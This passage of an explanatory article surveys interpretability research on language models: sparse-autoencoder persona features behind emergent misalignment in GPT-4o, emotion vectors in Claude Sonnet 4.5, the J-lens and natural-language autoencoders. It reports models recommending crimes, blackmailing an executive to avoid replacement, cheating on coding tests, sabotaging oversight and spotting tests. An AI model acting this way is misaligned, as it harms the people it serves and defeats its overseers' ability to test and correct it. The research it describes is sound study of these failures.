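*CLT-Forge* is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which makes outsiders less dependent on ready-made ones. Training one for a small model takes a manageable amount of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a transcoder with two million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. A transcoder with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours, they estimated.

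Work on open-weight models cannot determine how well the method works on later production versions of Claude, whose weights are private. Lindsey and colleagues did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best tool in the long run, and thought they would quite likely publish significantly different methods later.

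## Features that change how a chatbot behaves

An attribution graph explains one token of one answer, but a developer may need to know why a model misbehaves across many conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI published a study of such a case in GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

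Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that wrong advice in other fields had the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 unrelated prompts. A second model graded the responses and counted those that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

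The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to broad misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, describes a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted similarly, so weakened safety training does not fully explain the misbehaviour.

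Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suspected that training was strengthening something the model could already represent.

### The toxic persona feature

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used the base model, the version that existed before OpenAI trained it as an assistant. They then ran the original GPT-4o and the misaligned copies on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed:

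Δ*ᵢ* = mean of f*ᵢ* after fine-tuning − mean of f*ᵢ* before

The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one at every token. For the 40 that caused the most misbehaviour, they raised the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. This left ten features that could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned copies behave better.

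The most powerful feature was number 10 in the ranking. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks, especially instructions to play a character without rules. The researchers called it the toxic persona feature.

Steering towards the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Steering away from it almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour in the copy trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the copy trained on bad legal advice. The change in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned copy from every well-behaved one in the main comparison.

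Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of comparison on four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models back close to their normal rates of misaligned answers. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

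### Undoing the change with 120 examples

Wang and colleagues also reversed most of the misbehaviour with more training. They took the copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. OpenAI's summary reports 0% misalignment after 30 steps, or 120 examples, while the paper reports 0.1% after 35 steps, due to a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

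On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour were still more common after 180 steps of retraining than in the original model. The copy retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original model. Unrelated good examples may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour without removing the specific bad behaviour that led to it.

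### The feature that faded

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary and the same misaligned copies of GPT-4o to study the 1,000 features whose activations had fallen most after training on bad advice. Several were active on explanations, advice, or answers in question-and-answer text.

The feature that had fallen furthest was most active on instructional web pages written in a tone much like ChatGPT's. In chats, it was most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn, where it was also the most active feature in the dictionary. Steering towards it produced clear, practical advice, while steering away from it made the answers whimsical and abstract. OpenAI concluded that the feature represented the assistant persona.

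Steering towards this feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned copies, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. The other features that improved behaviour all made answers less coherent. But steering the original model away from many of the features that improved behaviour most did little to make it misbehave. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between persona features that drive misalignment and assistant features that protect against it.

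"Protect" may be too strong a word. If a feature pushes any answer towards sober, practical advice, adding it could hide the misbehaviour without reversing its cause. The finding that the feature fades is better supported, and Vetter and colleagues also found that misalignment training suppressed features for the assistant's identity in their open-weight models.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

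Anthropic has studied misbehaviour that arises without deliberately bad training. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words such as "calm", "desperate" and "proud" and derived a direction for each, instead of searching a dictionary of features.

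They had Claude write 1,200 short stories per emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the direction could not simply track the word. The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. The direction for an emotion *e* is:

v*ₑ* = m*ₑ* − m̄

Here m*ₑ* is the average for stories about that emotion and m̄ is the average across all the emotions. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these were unrelated to emotion. They called the results emotion vectors.

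The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising the dose from safe to dangerous made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active, even though only the number in the prompt changed.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude's preferences by having it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering Claude toward "blissful" while it read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering it toward "hostile" lowered the score by an average of 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead corresponds to winning about 77% of the time.

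Two safety tests produced the most striking results. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and may blackmail an executive after learning that the executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the other, Claude must write code to pass tests that no honest solution can pass, and it can either admit this or cheat.

| Behaviour | Emotion vector | Rate when steered away | Rate when steered towards |
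|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario (strength 0.05) | Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail in one scenario (strength 0.05) | Calm | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks (strength 0.1) | Desperate | About 5% | About 70% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks (strength 0.1) | Calm | About 65% | About 10% |

A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector was 5% of the average size of the residual stream. Without steering, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. The rise in cheating from 5% to 70% overstates the change from normal behaviour because it compares steering in opposite directions. On one coding task, Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering and every time with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05.

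The blackmail results come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot rather than the model customers used, because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone in it.

### What the vectors say about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on how a person behaves under the influence of an emotion. They state that these do not imply subjective experience, and they take no position on whether a language model could have any. Anthropic's shorter account for the public, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), includes the same caveat.

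The emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the researchers do not claim to have found a lasting mood. The same vectors represented emotions in Claude, the user and fictional characters. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to read a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. It did far better than chance on its own test data, but on ordinary documents it was most active on text with little emotional content.

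Even the word "functional" has met objections. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) notes that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. He argues that Claude's representations change its output without reorganising these processes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

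The labels may also be misleading. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these vectors can serve purposes with no clear human counterpart, and gives cheating on tests as an example. The "desperate" vector got its name from stories about people. In a coding task, the same vector could represent something narrower, such as repeated failure, and the steering results would be the same in either case.

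### From steering to causes

Both companies' studies move from claiming that steering a feature or direction changes a model's behaviour towards claiming that the feature or direction is why the model behaves that way. The second claim needs more evidence, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever 2*v* + 3*s* reaches 10, where *v* is the activation of a villain feature and *s* is the amount of a sarcasm direction in the activations. Bad training raises *v* from 0 to 6 and leaves *s* at 0.

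| Case | *v* | *s* | Total | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original model, sarcasm added | 0 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| After bad training | 6 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| After bad training, sarcasm subtracted | 6 | −2 | 6 | No |
| After bad training, villain feature reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Training did not change the sarcasm feature, yet steering with it causes the misbehaviour in the original model and stops it in the retrained one. A better test of whether a feature explains the effect of training is to reset only that feature to its original value. Resetting the villain feature stops the misbehaviour, but resetting the sarcasm feature has no effect.

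The GPT-4o study has other evidence for its explanation besides the steering results. The toxic persona feature became more active in the misaligned copies without steering. Wang and colleagues also added the feature to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. The model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad dataset and worse at predicting the correct answers in almost all the good ones. Training on wrong answers would therefore tend to strengthen the feature, which explains how training on wrong answers about cars could affect the model's answers about money.

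The feature is therefore probably part of the cause, but it is unclear how large a part. The researchers steered the misaligned copies away from the feature as strongly as they could while keeping the answers coherent, rather than returning the feature to its original level, so the experiment can't show how much of the misbehaviour came from the increase. The weaker effect on the legal-advice copy suggests that other changes mattered too.

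A chatbot can also give bad answers when the toxic persona feature is not very active. Wang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people. Some copies gave misaligned responses after only five to ten training steps. Many of their responses were also incoherent, and harmless datasets had nearly the same effect as bad ones. The researchers consider this a separate problem.

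A rival explanation for emergent misalignment is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different personas distinct, instead of just favouring a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines this possibility and proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its normal answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, a shift between personas would be enough to explain the change.

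A direction taken from a misaligned model may describe only the effects of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares them with an equal number of random directions. The paper describes this control as essential because an unrelated direction could affect the behaviour if features overlap.

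The evidence that emotion vectors affect Claude's behavior without steering is correlational. The "desperate" vector became more active as Claude failed one coding test after another, and less active after a cheating solution passed. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, it tended to be more active in the versions that produced more blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues say emotion vectors are "certainly not the only causal factors" but do not identify the others. A 5% steering push is small compared with the whole residual stream, but it could be large compared with the vector's ordinary variation.

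### Several directions with the same effect

Ten features could make GPT-4o misbehave, so no single feature controls misalignment. Several of the ten relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for descriptions of what not to do. Their directions are more alike than random ones but not the same, and the features produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a satire feature could cause factual errors.

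Researchers can also find such a direction without a dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activations on well-behaved answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misbehave, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved their behaviour. Removing the direction is closer to the reset in the made-up example than pushing strongly in the opposite direction.

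Steering Claude towards "desperate" or moderately towards "angry" increased blackmail, as did steering it away from "calm" or "nervous". These effects overlap. For instance, the "calm" vector directly lowers the score of the token "desperate", so reducing "calm" probably has some of the same effect as increasing "desperate". Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which is evidence against the simple explanation that negative emotions cause it and shows that not every disturbance to the activations increases it.

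### Side effects

OpenAI notes that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument". When steering was strong enough to make GPT-4o malicious, some answers were incoherent or broke off abruptly. Fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly.

Claude's answers remained readable, but reducing one fault could increase another. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but it also made Claude more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it should not have. Steering towards "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy, and steering away from these vectors made Claude harsher. One user claimed to paint the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but with more of the "loving" vector, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint scenes of hope.

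A single score can also hide a change for the worse. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding more made it less common, because Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. Strongly reducing "calm" often led to the same disclosure. The test did not count these disclosures as blackmail.

When Claude cheated while steered with less of the "calm" vector, its text included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." With more of the "desperate" vector, it cheated about as often, but its reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical, and a person reading only those transcripts could have missed what was driving the behaviour.

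### Warning before the tests

In one experiment, the toxic persona feature gave an earlier signal of misalignment than the main behavioural test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

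The feature also became more active in a copy of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. This copy scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but other tests showed it was more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. The increased activity was a correct warning, but it didn't show what the problem was. Steering with the feature increased sabotage but not the kind of deception the researchers had measured.

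Both cases benefited from hindsight, because the researchers had chosen the features by studying copies they already knew were misaligned. They partly addressed this by ranking features again using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read the top 100 labels would have seen all four, but would still have had to recognise them as a threat and find prompts to test them on.

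The comparison also used one particular behavioural test. In the experiment with mixtures of secure and insecure code, a test for insecure code detected a problem before broader tests did, so choosing better behavioural tests can also give earlier warning. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which made the relevant features stand out. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training on more varied data might require different tools.

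Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a spike in the "desperate" vector could trigger closer checks. In the blackmail test, this vector was more active on the riskier prompts before Claude had written anything. But it was also active when Claude read a frightened employee's email, when a user described being evicted, and when a coding session had used up much of its token budget. An alarm based on this vector alone would probably go off in many harmless conversations.

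## Turning internal states into words

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs give researchers numbered features to label and connect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these outputs are still complex. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that translate activations directly into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to write. A natural-language autoencoder uses one language model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Either method can produce a wrong readout that is as easy to read as a correct one.

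### One map for each layer

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. When a process turns one list of numbers into another, each entry is how much one output number changes for a small change in one input number. For the J-lens, the input is the residual stream at a middle layer, and the output is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. Attribution graphs use a similar table to calculate their edges, but for a single prompt.

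A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever that prompt happens to do with the concept. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, isolated the general tendency by averaging:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂x_final(*t′*) / ∂x_ℓ(*t*), over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t′* ≥ *t*

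They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Each passage contains 8,256 pairs of positions, so the average for a layer covers about eight million pairs and yields a single table. To read an activation x at that layer, they compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · x)

Here norm rescales the list, and W_U is the table the model uses to turn its final list into token scores. The lens therefore replaces all the later layers with one linear map.

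Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and W_U uses the first to score "spider" and the second to score "web". The researchers measure the Jacobian at two positions.

| | Effect of raising the first number by 1 | Effect of raising the second number by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position A | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Position B | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The first number promotes "web" at one position and suppresses it at the other, so its effects cancel in the average. The second number promotes "spider" at both. For an activation of (1, 3), the average map gives 3 × (2, 0), or (6, 0), so the lens outputs "spider".

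An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activation. In the example, its top word would be "web", with a score of 3 against 1 for "spider". The logit lens nearly agrees with the J-lens in the last layers of a real model, where the residual stream is close to its final form, but it often gives meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens fits a map for each layer that predicts the model's output as well as possible. It tends to give the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. On one question where Claude used "Mars" as an intermediate step, the tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from about a third of the way through the network, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

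### The unwritten spider

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but it appears in the J-lens readout at the middle layers.

To test whether Claude used this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude's top answer became "6", the number of legs on an ant.

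The test was repeated on 50 two-step questions, with each replacement concept chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, so Claude seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained a trace of "8".

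The lens can also show several steps in order. Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49. In the readout, 21 reached the top first, about 71% of the way through the network. The next intermediate result, 42, followed about 8% later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

Some results resemble the earlier ones from Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the method and models differ. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed both of the last two words, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

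### A small part of the activation

Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so adding up enough of these directions can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce using only positive weights. The J-space part of Sonnet 4.5's activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variation.

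The researchers tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. They derived directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. In one test, Claude thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. The researchers swapped in another item and checked whether it was among Claude's five most likely answers. The other test used 90 two-step questions and required the new answer to rank first.

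| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the J-space part typically made up only 6 to 7% of the variation in a concept's direction. The last row suggests that the remainder acts mostly by changing the J-space at later layers.

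A model can use the same representation for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between numbers failed in all 48. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, perhaps because Claude represents small numbers in some other way.

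Claude can also use information without putting it in the J-space. The researchers gave it eight passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the direction for the correct language with the direction for another. When they swapped Spanish with French, Claude said the Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

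Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words Claude was about to write. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements was almost unaffected, but summaries and translations were much worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when Claude wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

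Anthropic told the public that Claude still interacted normally without its J-space but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is a broad description of results from fourteen tasks, in which the losses varied widely.

### Is it a global workspace?

Global workspace theory is an account of conscious access, the ability to report a piece of information and reason with it. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and in parallel. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

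The J-space has several of these properties. Claude can report its contents, use them in different tasks and, to some extent, control them. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top word in the readout. The J-space's capacity is also small. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readout at any point, and only one or two at a single layer.

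The network's weights also favour J-lens directions. In the middle layers, the MLP amplified them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which Claude detected an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

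In another test, which did not depend on the lens, the researchers blended the input lists for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other. Global workspace theory predicts a similar sudden commitment, called ignition, when information enters the workspace. But any network that sorts its inputs into categories might do the same, so this result is weaker evidence for the theory than the swaps are.

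The main objection is that the theory relies on signals in the brain that loop back and sustain one another, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Gurnee and colleagues respond that a transformer's depth may serve the same function as these loops, and that a model can also write text and read it back. They have not found the separate specialised processes that the theory describes, and say that language models share only some of the workspace's architecture.

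The evidence is also partly circular. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so we would expect Claude to be able to report them. Their role in silent reasoning, however, is a real discovery. The boundary of the J-space depends on how many directions the researchers allow, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". They also suggest defining a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. They cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

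The account led to one successful prediction. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it to say something different should change its reasoning even when it stays silent. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst possible. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

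Anthropic consulted the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Their involvement made the comparison better informed, but it also means they were not wholly detached reviewers.

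*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space has captured something significant whether or not the global workspace analogy holds, but warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact. The paper did little to change the reviewers' view on whether models are conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Removing part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, but it did the same to its descriptions of a person waiting for bad news. The effect therefore concerns how Claude writes about experience in general and is not evidence that Claude has any.

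The causal findings matter more for interpretability than the name "workspace" does. The name is reasonable for a shared set of representations with these functions, as long as readers do not take it to mean that the mechanism matches the brain's.

### The J++ lens

The J-lens is usually hard to read in roughly the first third of a model. Either the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the lens misses it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides some evidence for the second possibility, since the R-lens gives clearer early readouts and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. The R-lens runs the model as usual but calculates the derivatives differently. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the changes include treating certain scaling factors in the network as constants.

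Averaging also causes problems, because some positions have very noisy derivatives. Suppose the earlier example had a third position, C, where the first number has no effect and raising the second by 1 changes the output by (−10, 4). The average effect of the second number would become (−2, 4/3), and the lens would turn the activation (1, 3) into (−6, 4), changing its reading from "spider" to "web".

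In October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens to deal with this. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combine them with learned weights:

J⁺⁺(ℓ) = Σ*_c_* w*_c_* · J*_c_*(ℓ)

J*_c_* is the Jacobian for cluster *c*, and w*_c_* is its weight. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In the example, giving C's cluster a weight of zero restores "spider". The method also uses the R-lens's derivatives and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one linear map per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

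Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or R-lens across their tests. They present the work as preliminary. Discarding poor readouts is also risky. A readout can look poor because the derivatives are noisy or because the model's state has no simple description in words.

It is also unclear how widely any of these lenses work. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. This may be consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens worse at predicting Sonnet 4.5's output through most of the network. But in the replication, the J-lens also failed on the task where the theory predicts an advantage. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because the replication used 30 passages and then 150, while as few as ten were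 enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Sonnet 4.5, and nobody yet knows how the J-space depends on model size.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

The J-lens gives a list of tokens without showing how they relate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a more expressive method, natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), trained on activations from three production models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

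An NLA starts with two copies of the model it will study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation, R(z). Training reduces the average error:

L = mean of ‖x − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions explain:

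share explained = 1 − L / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. If the activations vary around it by 10 and the error is 3, the share is 0.7.

Untrained copies produced nonsense because the verbaliser had never received an activation as input. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a share of about 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8.

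The descriptions helped explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. The data strongly supports this explanation because the researchers could inspect it without the NLA.

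### Faithful or merely plausible

The NLA's training goal does not require a description to be true or even readable. Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which odd phrases carry information that a human reader would miss. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from normal language discourage this but do not rule it out.

NLA descriptions also contain false claims. The description for a text about a dynasty, for example, might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes instead of details. Readers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model suspects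 or intends.

Researchers can partly test a description by editing it and seeing how the change affects the model. They took a description of Opus 4.6's activation just before it completed the couplet about the carrot, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they steered the model with the difference between the two outputs, "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although steering worked only about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but not that every claim in the original description was true. That description quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, which was not in the prompt.

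The J-lens leaves less room for invention because it does not write prose or learn from descriptions, but people can still invent explanations for its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about various concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the readout anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the version of the model before its assistant training. "Damn" never appeared when they told the model to think about the concept. Claude may have noticed its failure, but "damn" could also be a response to the instruction itself. The researchers call their interpretation speculative and did not test it by intervention.

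Agreement between NLA descriptions and the J-lens can make an interpretation more credible, because the two methods work so differently that they are unlikely to share every error. Gurnee and colleagues compared them on tests of Opus 4.6, at 198 positions where NLA descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested and 594 where they did not. A score based on two J-lens words, "fictional" and "simulation", ranked a position from the first group above one from the second 85% of the time.

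The two tools gave different results for the Russian reply. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", but the J-lens, read at one layer, showed nothing specifically Russian there. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply, so the model did not need that word. This is consistent with the NLA descriptions but does not establish when the idea of Russian first arose. Gurnee and colleagues also scored AI investigators that used each tool, but they treated the NLA findings as the truth, so those scores cannot show which tool was right.

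### States without words

The J-lens misses some concepts only because they have no token of their own. When Claude represents "blackmail", the lens shows the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words by averaging Claude's activations on passages where each word would come next. This lens could read "blackmail", and using it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the composer's nationality in Claude's answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer.

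Other states do not appear in the J-lens readout. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. So Claude can act on a count that the J-lens does not show. The lens might miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way.

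An NLA always produces a description, so it has no natural way to indicate that a state cannot be put into words. Such a state might show up as a large reconstruction error, strange wording, or a fluent description of something else. NLAs leave 20 to 40% of the variation unexplained, so their descriptions could be missing a good deal. The size of that share is a poor guide to its importance, since the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations but carries most of the effect on its answers to two-step questions.

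## Internal evidence in safety tests and incident investigations

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone fully understands it. Anthropic now uses several of the methods described so far to help make that decision. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers release with their models.

Much of this work concerns whether the model recognises that it is being tested. A safety test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and a model that recognises a test might refuse a request that it would accept from a customer. Anthropic calls this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is verbalised if the model mentions the test in its answer or chain of thought, and unverbalised if only the activations indicate it.

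### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for unverbalised awareness with two tools. One was a linear probe. The researchers generated prompts that explicitly described a situation as a test, for example with the words "this is a test", and others that described the same situation without saying so. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations:

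v = m_test − m_plain

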